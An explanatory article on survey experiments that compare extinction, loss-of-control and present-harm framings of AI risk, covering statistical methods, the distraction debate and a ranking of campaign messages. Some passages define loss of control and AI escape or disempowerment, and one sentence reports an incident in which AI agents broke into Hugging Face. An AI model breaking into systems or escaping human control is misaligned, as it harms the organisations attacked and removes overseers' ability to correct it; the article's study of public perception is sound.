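# Survey experiments comparing extinction, loss-of-control and present-harm framings of AI risk

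## How researchers test descriptions of AI risk

Researchers and campaign groups use surveys to learn how the public reacts to different descriptions of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In a typical study, some respondents read that AI could wipe out humanity, and others read that it is already putting people out of work. The researchers then compare how worried the groups are or how strongly they favor regulation.

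Much of this work responds to a dispute over which AI risks to emphasize. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics object that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this claim the distraction hypothesis. Campaigners want to know which description makes people concerned enough to support new rules.

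### Three framings

A message's framing is the aspect of an issue that it stresses. Three framings of AI risk recur in the studies: extinction, loss of control and present harm.

- Extinction framing: "Advanced AI could kill every human being on Earth."
- Loss-of-control framing: "AI systems could escape human control, and we might never get it back."
- Present-harm framing: "AI is taking people's jobs and spreading false stories right now."

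Extinction and loss of control are separate risks, and either could occur without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Extinction is the most extreme outcome that might follow. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares loss of control to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also notes that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without any loss of control, for instance through malicious use.

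Other authors use different terms for this distinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves "strict" loss of control for events whose harm nobody can contain, notably extinction, and calls lesser forms "bounded". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing control step by step, without a sudden takeover.

The word "existential" covers both extinction and loss of control, so an existential framing mixes the two. This causes much of the confusion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts the permanent disempowerment of roughly all humans as an existential catastrophe, even if they stay alive, because it would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to human civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential" similarly broadly and keeps "extinction" for the death of all living humans.

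Studies often combine extinction and loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative as one in which AI eludes human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences, so any effect of their headlines cannot be attributed to either claim alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, combined the two in a single question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Other respondents, asked for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. This is odd because the second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture, though the paper treats the answers as mostly consistent.

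The public distinguishes between extinction and loss of control when pollsters ask about them separately. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants in a 2023 poll agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These shares add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both items, at least 5% of them agreed with both statements.

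### Five kinds of study

A randomized experiment measures how a message affects the people who read it. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to read a message or to join a control group, which sees a neutral message or none, and everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, so the difference between their average answers is the treatment effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, people read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. This design supports a narrow causal claim about how a whole set of headlines affected the answers people gave at the time. It can't show which headline caused the effect.

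A before-and-after test usually has no control group. The same people answer questions, receive a message or attend an event, and answer again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of this kind from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. These tests measure how far the audience's views moved, but they give only weak evidence that the message or event caused the change. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question more, or because they have guessed what the organizers hoped to hear (a demand effect). The evidence is somewhat stronger when little time passes between the two answers.

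Some studies ask people whether their own views changed, which is weaker evidence still. In a pilot that Wilson posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, readers spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then reported increased concern. The 79% reflects readers' beliefs about how their views changed, which can't be checked against an earlier answer.

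Campaigners with a long list of possible messages often use MaxDiff, a method in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Researchers combine the picks from many sets to rank the whole list. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes campaigns centered on extinction, draws on a ranking of this kind. MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer to the others. A respondent may pick a message about children because she already agreed with it, so the ranking can't show whether reading a message changes people's concern or policy views.

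In a moderated dial group, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, and a moderator discusses it with them. The readings show which passages gain or lose support, and among which listeners. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the message-research firm Engagious, covers two rounds. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies; liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious rewrote the script for the second round, but in the same weeks the public learned the full extent of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into that company. The design therefore cannot show whether any better reception in the second round came from the new script or from the news. Dials are useful for finding weak passages, but they do not establish how a message affects the public at large.

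An opinion poll estimates what share of a population gives a certain answer at a certain date, but it doesn't show why. If two polls word the risk differently and get different results, the difference may come from the wording, the date, the sample or the earlier questions. Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording by assigning wordings at random within one poll, which makes that part of the poll an experiment. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, did this in a survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents judged whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed, and the choice of term made no statistically detectable difference.

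### What respondents report

A claim that a message "raised concern" could refer to any of several outcomes. The sample questions below are invented.

| Outcome | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is AI to cause this within ten years? |
| Perceived severity | If it happened, how bad would it be? |
| Worry | How worried are you about it? |
| Salience | Which problems facing the country are most important? |
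| Support for a policy | Do you favor a law that requires safety tests for AI? |
| Action | Will you sign this petition now? |

Likelihood and severity are the most clearly distinct measures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely but very severe event can be just as worrying as a probable one, and ordinary respondents do distinguish likelihood from severity. When GovAI had Americans rate 15 global risks, they rated weapons of mass destruction among the least likely, at 49%, but gave them the highest impact score. They rated natural disasters the most likely, at 69%, and put "harmful consequences of AI" near the bottom for both likelihood and impact. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) also separates likelihood from severity, across 18 AI scenarios, and finds that US voters consider existential risks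 more likely than AI experts do.

A question about worry or concern combines how likely people think a harm is with how bad they think it would be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 86% of the researchers rated the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, but acknowledges that its data cannot show whether they thought it especially likely, especially disastrous or both. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi measured AI's "capability" to cause harm with an item that they later realized might conflate likelihood and impact, so they added separate scales.

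Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. In the 2023 poll with the extinction item, 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today, but they did not have to rank AI above health care or prices to agree. A message could make people much more worried about AI without changing its rank.

Support for a policy does not have to depend on worry about AI risk. In Engagious' first round, participants backed six policy interventions whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risks. A person who favors a rule may also do nothing to bring it about, so Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition separately from signing one.

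### Reading a difference between two groups

In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 people, half read a loss-of-control message and half form the control group. All of them rate their worry about AI from 1 to 10. The message group averages 6.3 and the control group 6.0, so the treatment effect is 0.3 points. Answers vary a good deal within both groups, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2.5.

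Another random draw of respondents would give a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from draw to draw:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5^2}{1000}+\frac{2.5^2}{1000}} \approx 0.11$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.3, from about 0.08 to 0.52 points. The data are reasonably compatible with a true effect anywhere in that range. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the method, meaning that over many valid studies, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so a leading question or an unrepresentative sample can make the estimate wrong by more than the interval suggests.

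Researchers calculate the P value by assuming that the message has no effect. If that were true, about 7 in every 1,000 such experiments would still show a gap of 0.3 or more in either direction, so P is about 0.007. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when P is below 0.05. A P value of 0.007 does not mean there is a 0.7% chance that the message has no effect. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn against this kind of misreading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written on behalf of the American Statistical Association. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

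A small P value does not mean that an effect is large. With 20,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.05 points on the ten-point scale would pass the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but hardly any campaigners would care about a difference that small. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their answers. A rise of 0.3 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by three points.

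Testing many outcomes at once makes false positives more likely. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they published the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. If none of the 69 effects existed, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce three or four "significant" results on average. Adjusted P values correct for this. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests or, equivalently, multiplies each P value by that number. With ten tests, the threshold falls to 0.005, and the invented result, at 0.007, no longer passes. GovAI ran 13 tests in one comparison, so it did not treat a difference with a P value of 0.010 as significant. Adjustment raised the P value in one of Hoes and Gilardi's tests from 0.04 to 0.25.

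A result that misses the significance threshold does not show that there is no effect. If the invented groups shrank to 200 people each and the gap stayed at 0.3, the standard error would rise to 0.25 and P to about 0.23, and the interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.79. The estimated effect would be the same, but the study would be too small to distinguish it from zero or to rule out an effect more than twice as large. A real effect can also go undetected because most people already answer near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). This matters especially for the distraction hypothesis, since a study that finds no significant fall in concern about present harms may still be consistent with one, and the interval shows how large it could be.

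To claim that one framing works better than another, researchers have to test the two against each other, not just compare each with the control group. Suppose a third group of 1,000 people reads an extinction message and ends up 0.18 above the control group, with a P value of 0.11. The loss-of-control message had a statistically significant effect and the extinction message did not, but the two differ by only 0.12, and the P value for that difference is about 0.28. These results don't establish that the loss-of-control message works better.

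## Three experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to Crawford and Calo, who warned in *Nature* in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could direct resources unproductively. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews published in 2022, records a similar worry that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from pressing issues. One expert said that such stories are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

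The May 2023 statement on extinction turned this worry into a public dispute. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared a day later. It accepts that a future AI system might go rogue and wipe out humanity, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. People who use AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same damage much sooner.

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's charge that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued similarly in *Scientific American*, calling the voluntary commitments that AI executives gave President Biden that summer toothless and writing that the companies'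 research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument from pieces like these. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
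- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not disinterested referees.)

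Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is ChatGPT, which excited investors and alarmed people at the same time. They also doubt that AI executives owe their influence over policy to talk of existential risk, because tobacco and energy executives had plenty of influence too, and used it to play down the dangers of their products.

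The evidence that companies steer debate toward the future is also thin. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, agreed with the critics that current problems deserved full attention.

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the legislature had already passed the vetoed bill, SB 1047, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists among the signs of growing policy interest in existential risk. The veto was the governor's decision, and it doesn't show what lawmakers would otherwise have done with the time they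 spent on the bill.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because a warning about one danger of AI may lead people to think about others. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about current AI might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider ineffective. A regulator with a limited budget would have to choose between the two concerns.

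Experiments can show whether extinction warnings shift people's concern, but not whether it should shift, which depends partly on how large the existential risk is. If the risk is substantial, moving some attention toward it is good prioritizing, but if it is negligible, any attention to it is wasted, even if concern about present harms doesn't fall. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk and argues that the case for this risk should be as strong as the policy interest it has attracted.

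All four effects in the first premise concern investors, companies and politicians. Hoes and Gilardi instead tested how reading the news affects what ordinary people think. If extinction stories made voters care less about biased algorithms or job losses, legislators would have less reason to act on those problems.

### What participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran their experiments on Prolific, an online survey panel. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part in more than one study.

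| | Date in 2024 | Participants | Preregistered hypotheses | Statements each person rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 1 | 3,000 in the US | 18 | One of each kind, chosen at random |
| Study 2 | May 21 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 27 | One of each kind, chosen at random |
| Study 3 | June 13 | 4,800 in the US | 24 | All of them, in random order |

The "kinds" are existential risks, immediate risks (Hoes and Gilardi's term for present harms) and benefits. A factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to go together, indicated that participants treated existential and immediate risks as distinct.

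Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and the short lead texts beneath them and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*. This removed much of the difference in tone between, for example, a frightening tabloid headline and a sober broadsheet one, so any gap between the groups that read headlines most likely comes from the subject matter.

The control group is less helpful here because it read nothing. A difference between it and the existential group combines the effect of reading about catastrophe with the effect of reading any news about AI just before a survey. If any alarming AI story makes people rate every AI risk a little higher, that general rise could hide a small loss of concern about present harms. Comparing the existential group with the group that read about present harms would deal with this problem. It would also more closely match the critics' complaint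 that one kind of story takes the place of the other. The article plots the ratings of all four groups, but its text reports only the effects of the existential headlines.

Three questions produced the main results:

- Capability: participants rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" an issue.
- Likelihood: they judged how likely the outcomes were to occur "within the next ten years".
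- Impact: "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?"

The wording of the three questions limits what the answers mean. The capability question covers both whether AI could cause a disaster and whether it probably will, though a person may believe only the first. The likelihood question covers only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 should give it a low rating. A "significant" impact isn't necessarily bad, and participants rated the impact of AI's benefits with the same question. None of the three questions measures how worried people are, so Hoes and Gilardi are inferring "concern" from these ratings.

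### What the existential headlines changed

The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. A positive number means that people who read these headlines gave higher ratings. The article rounds some P values to 0.00, which means they were below 0.005.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
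| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

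The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. This is the best-supported result, since it appeared in both Study 1 and Study 3, but the effect is modest. In Study 1, ratings rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. In Study 3, they rose by 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, or only about 3% of the range, and this rise was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The effect seems real, but its apparent size depends on the response format.

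AI's perceived capability to cause present harms also rose. In Study 1 the increase of 0.18 was clearly distinguishable from zero even after adjustment, contrary to the distraction hypothesis. Study 3 also found an increase, but the evidence was weaker. A story about AI escaping control may make AI seem more powerful, and therefore more capable of causing all sorts of damage. The increase could also come from reading any AI news at all, since the control group read none.

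Nothing in the study, including the headlines, made existential risks the main worry. In Study 3, participants rated present harms higher than existential risks for both capability and likelihood, even in the existential group. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is strange when the comparison is between human catastrophe and biased decisions or lost jobs. Perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale, or people discount the impact of events they don't expect to happen.

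### Why the impact results disagree

The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42. In Study 3, which used the same question and scale, it rose by 0.11 (P = 0.45).

The article's text gives no confidence interval for that second result, but the estimate and the P value are enough to approximate one. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so:

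$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{0.11}{0.755} \approx 0.146$$

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } +0.40$$

Study 3 is therefore reasonably compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.18 points, or 2% of the distance from 1 to 10, to a rise of 0.40. The Study 2 estimate is well below this range.

A result outside another study's interval isn't itself proof that the studies differ, because the outside result has its own uncertainty. For the Study 2 result, P was below 0.005, so its standard error was at most about 0.15. The two estimates are 0.53 apart, and the standard error of that gap is at most:

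$$\sqrt{0.146^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.21$$

The P value for the gap is about 0.01 or lower, so chance alone would seldom produce such a large disagreement between two particular estimates. But this pair stood out only after the results were in, and the project had 69 hypotheses, so chance could still explain the gap. Study 2's adjusted P value of 0.051 is similarly inconclusive. It narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance, but it is not meaningfully different from 0.049.

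The samples also differed, with half of Study 2's participants British and all of Study 3's American. This can't explain much unless British readers reacted very strongly. If the Americans in Study 2 had shown the same rise of 0.11 as those in Study 3, the British half would have needed a fall of about 0.95 to bring the average down to −0.42, which is more than twice the size of any other effect in the table.

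The change in procedure looks like a more promising explanation. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, and in Study 3 each person rated all of them. Because Study 2 chose the statements at random, its average also covers the full set. Rating more statements should therefore not change the result by itself, but it could do so by changing what people compare.

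Someone in Study 2 who has just read five headlines about AI destroying humanity may save the top of the scale for catastrophes. She might then rate the impact of biased hiring software a 7 instead of an 8, even though her opinion of the software hasn't changed. In Study 3, people in the control group rated the full list of existential statements, so many of them would have had catastrophe in mind too. Both groups would then have used the scale in the same way, and the gap between them would have disappeared.

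This explanation fits the results, but Hoes and Gilardi did not test it. A single study could easily do so by randomly assigning people to rate either one statement or all of them. If the fall appeared only among those who rated one, the comparison between statements would be the likely cause.

Study 2 gives another reason not to read the fall as a simple loss of concern. The headlines that lowered the rated impact of present harms also raised their rated likelihood by 0.36, although that rise is far from significant after adjustment. If the control group averaged 7 on both scales, and concern is very roughly likelihood multiplied by impact, concern would be 49 in the control group and about 48.4 in the existential group. With these invented averages, the existential group would see present harms as a bit less serious and a bit more probable, and its overall concern would be almost the same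 as the control group's.

### "Do not distract" or "no consistent evidence"

Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more strongly in the title and discussion than in the results section. They write in the title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, and in the discussion that exposure "does not reduce" concern about those harms. In the results section, they write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

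Their results support only the careful version. To show that there is no distraction worth caring about, researchers would have to specify the smallest fall that matters and show that the confidence interval rules out a fall of that size. The article specifies no such threshold. For impact, Study 3 comfortably rules out a fall of half a point on the ten-point scale, but not a fall of a tenth of a point.

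The same method gives an interval of about −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood in Study 3, and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. Large falls look unlikely on all three ratings, though small ones remain possible.

Study 2 should also be considered. Averaging the two impact results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.15, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.06. The true average may be slightly lower, because the rounded P value for Study 2 only sets an upper limit on its standard error. The average is also weak evidence because the two results disagree so much, and the interval does not account for whatever made them differ. Still, the combined studies do not clearly show that impact ratings were unaffected.

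The capability results, by contrast, make the strong form of the hypothesis look doubtful. If catastrophic headlines made people stop thinking about present harms, the capability and likelihood ratings should have fallen along with the impact ratings, but none of the reported estimates for either fell.

The article doesn't give effects in its text for some of the outcomes most relevant to the dispute. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes by impact. Ranking is a harder test than rating because moving extinction up a list pushes something else down, and critics who say that attention is limited are concerned with this kind of trade-off. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the importance people gave to other social issues, their support for a petition for responsible AI development and their willingness to sign one. Study 2 added questions about AI policy.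 They dropped these outcomes from Study 3. The article therefore provides no grounds for saying that the headlines raised or lowered support for regulation.

The article's text also does not report the reverse effect, whether headlines about present harms reduced concern about existential risk. The two effects may differ, because present harms started with higher ratings and concern about them may be harder to reduce.

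Public summaries vary in how much of this caution they keep. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a fair description. The 2026 post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which urges campaigners to lead with concrete harms, repeats the stronger claim that warnings raise concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about any nearer-term problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more narrowly treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and leaves open the effect on institutions.

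### Attention outside the survey

A survey is a poor way to detect distraction because asking about present harms makes people think about them, including everyone in the existential group. Outside a survey, someone who has just read a story about extinction may never get to the one about biased hiring software. She could spend less time thinking about present harms and still report as much concern as ever if a pollster asked.

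Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* offers one account of how this could happen. People and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a prominent warning can draw far more attention than its original audience gave it. The essay's main concern was problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics, but the same process could also divert attention from AI's present harms.

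*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a more bureaucratic way that present harms could be neglected. If officials and funders came to define AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems, projects on present harms would automatically lose priority, and experts on those harms would have no place in political discussions of AI safety. Developers could then talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. This scenario is hypothetical, but institutions could neglect present harms in this way without any citizen becoming less worried about them, and experiments that test how headlines affect the public could not detect it.

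*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyzed news from 27 countries and found that societal risks, especially economic and political ones, received the most coverage, followed by legal, cognitive and content-safety risks. Existential risks made up a small part of the reporting and ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. The sample includes only English-language coverage and none from Latin America. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasize tangible harms more than researchers do. Misinformation, for example, is more prominent in the news than in academic papers on AI risk, where it ranks seventh.

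If extinction takes up a small share of coverage, it can't have displaced a large amount of other reporting. But its share may understate its influence. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that reporting became more focused on risk after ChatGPT's release, and that unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" became more common. A reader could take such a phrase to mean job losses or human extinction, and counting stories by type of risk won't show which.

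Who leads the debate also matters, since critics say that executives dominate it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion writing in Sweden, concludes that academics, rather than politicians, led the debate there. This doesn't settle the matter, because Sweden is one small country and most of the big AI companies are elsewhere.

Critics' most striking figures are about funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that fear of superintelligence already shapes how funders allocate resources. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, directed to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. But ten American philanthropies announced in November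 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms.

These totals show that existential risk attracts a lot of money, but not where the money would have gone otherwise. The critics are right if donors would have spent it on present harms from AI. If donors would have spent it on something unrelated to AI, people working on present harms lost nothing.

Of the works that Swoboda and colleagues cite, a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald looks in the most detail for evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He examined policy, Google searches, social media followers and grants after existential risk became prominent that spring, and mostly found no sign that present harms had lost attention or funding. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the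 Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021.

The search data are less reassuring than Swoboda and colleagues suggest when they write that interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady. Grunewald estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, people and organizations, controlling for general interest in AI. Ten of the 14 estimates had intervals that included zero. For each standard deviation increase in searches for existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3. The intervals for both declines excluded zero. Copyright is a poor measure of interest in AI's harms, because most copyright disputes have nothing to do with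 AI.

All of these estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drives interest in both subjects, which Grunewald acknowledges is false. A new chatbot can set off stories about extinction and about cheating in schools in the same week, and the two would then rise together even if one were taking readers from the other. "AI ethics" grew overall, but it might have grown more without the extinction stories. The grant evidence has a similar weakness, because foundations can take months to decide and some may have decided before the spring.

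The evidence on governments is just as mixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers argued that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labor is sensible if those bodies do the work, but otherwise it is an example of distraction. In the US Congress, members of both parties introduced bills that year on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes, though introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

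After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, wrote that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He separated the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither worry had come true. He believed that campaigners on existential risk and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, though they were reluctant to cooperate. In 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still described the question as contested, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

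Records of what legislators discuss would allow a closer look at whether extinction warnings distract them from present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, to study the industry's influence on early legislation. Researchers could use the same transcripts to measure how much time senators spent on extinction and how much on present harms. They would still need to estimate how senators would have divided that time without the extinction warnings.

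## A ranking of eighteen campaign messages

Trippenbach and colleagues have a different complaint, that most people ignore extinction warnings. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want governments to guard against catastrophic AI risks, and they think campaigners will achieve this sooner by talking about jobs and children.

To test this advice, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, through five online panels. Respondents compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing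 a petition or contacting a representative.

### How picks become scores

In the MaxDiff test, each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairings, because the best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, for a total of 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message.

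The simplest way to score a message is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked best} - \text{times picked worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

If a hypothetical message were shown 3,540 times and respondents picked it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be (1,200 − 600)/3,540, or about 0.17. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a score of zero means that respondents picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

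With ordinary ratings, many people give high marks to every message about a worthy cause, so the researcher can't tell the messages apart. MaxDiff avoids this by making people pick one "best" and one "worst" message in each question. The scores of messages shown equally often must therefore average zero, so some of the 18 messages had to score zero or less, even if every one of them would have persuaded people.

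### Jobs at the top, existential risk at the bottom

Messages on jobs scored highest on average, followed by those on children. Messages on weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall.

The order varied between groups of respondents:

| Respondents | What stood out |
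|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Strong response to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Strong response to children, jobs and weapons of mass destruction |
| Women | Stronger response to children than men had |
| People without children | Children came second |
| Trump voters | Strong response to weapons of mass destruction |

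Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results for 18- to 24-year-olds contradict this. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that proposes a communications body for AI safety, repeats the claim that existential risk did worst in every group, although its author says "almost every" in a later comment.

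The exception for young adults is also weak evidence. A sample of this size would normally include only about 130 people aged 18 to 24, and chance could easily move a theme up or down a place in a group that small.

In the full sample, the wording of the messages creates more uncertainty than the number of respondents. One mental health message did very badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the mental health theme would have averaged zero instead of scoring negative. Trippenbach and colleagues sensibly conclude that other mental health messages might do better, but they don't apply the same caution to existential risk, which also had only three messages.

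A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If people picked at random, half of all showings would count as zero, a quarter as +1 and a quarter as −1. The standard error of one message's score would then be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{3{,}540}} \approx 0.012$$

This gives a 95% margin of about 0.02 either way, or about 0.04 if each person's verdict on a message never changed. Weighting would widen it somewhat. But if the true scores of all the messages a campaigner might write about existential risk had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), an average of three such messages would have a standard error of 0.15/√3, or about 0.09, and a margin of about 0.17. The researchers could shrink this margin by writing more messages, but not by surveying more people.

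The researchers also varied the tactics. Some messages stated a risk, while others told a story or appealed to what most people think. For jobs and children, stating the risk worked best. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the tactic. That may be true, but each theme had only three messages, so each comparison of tactics within a theme depends on one or two sentences.

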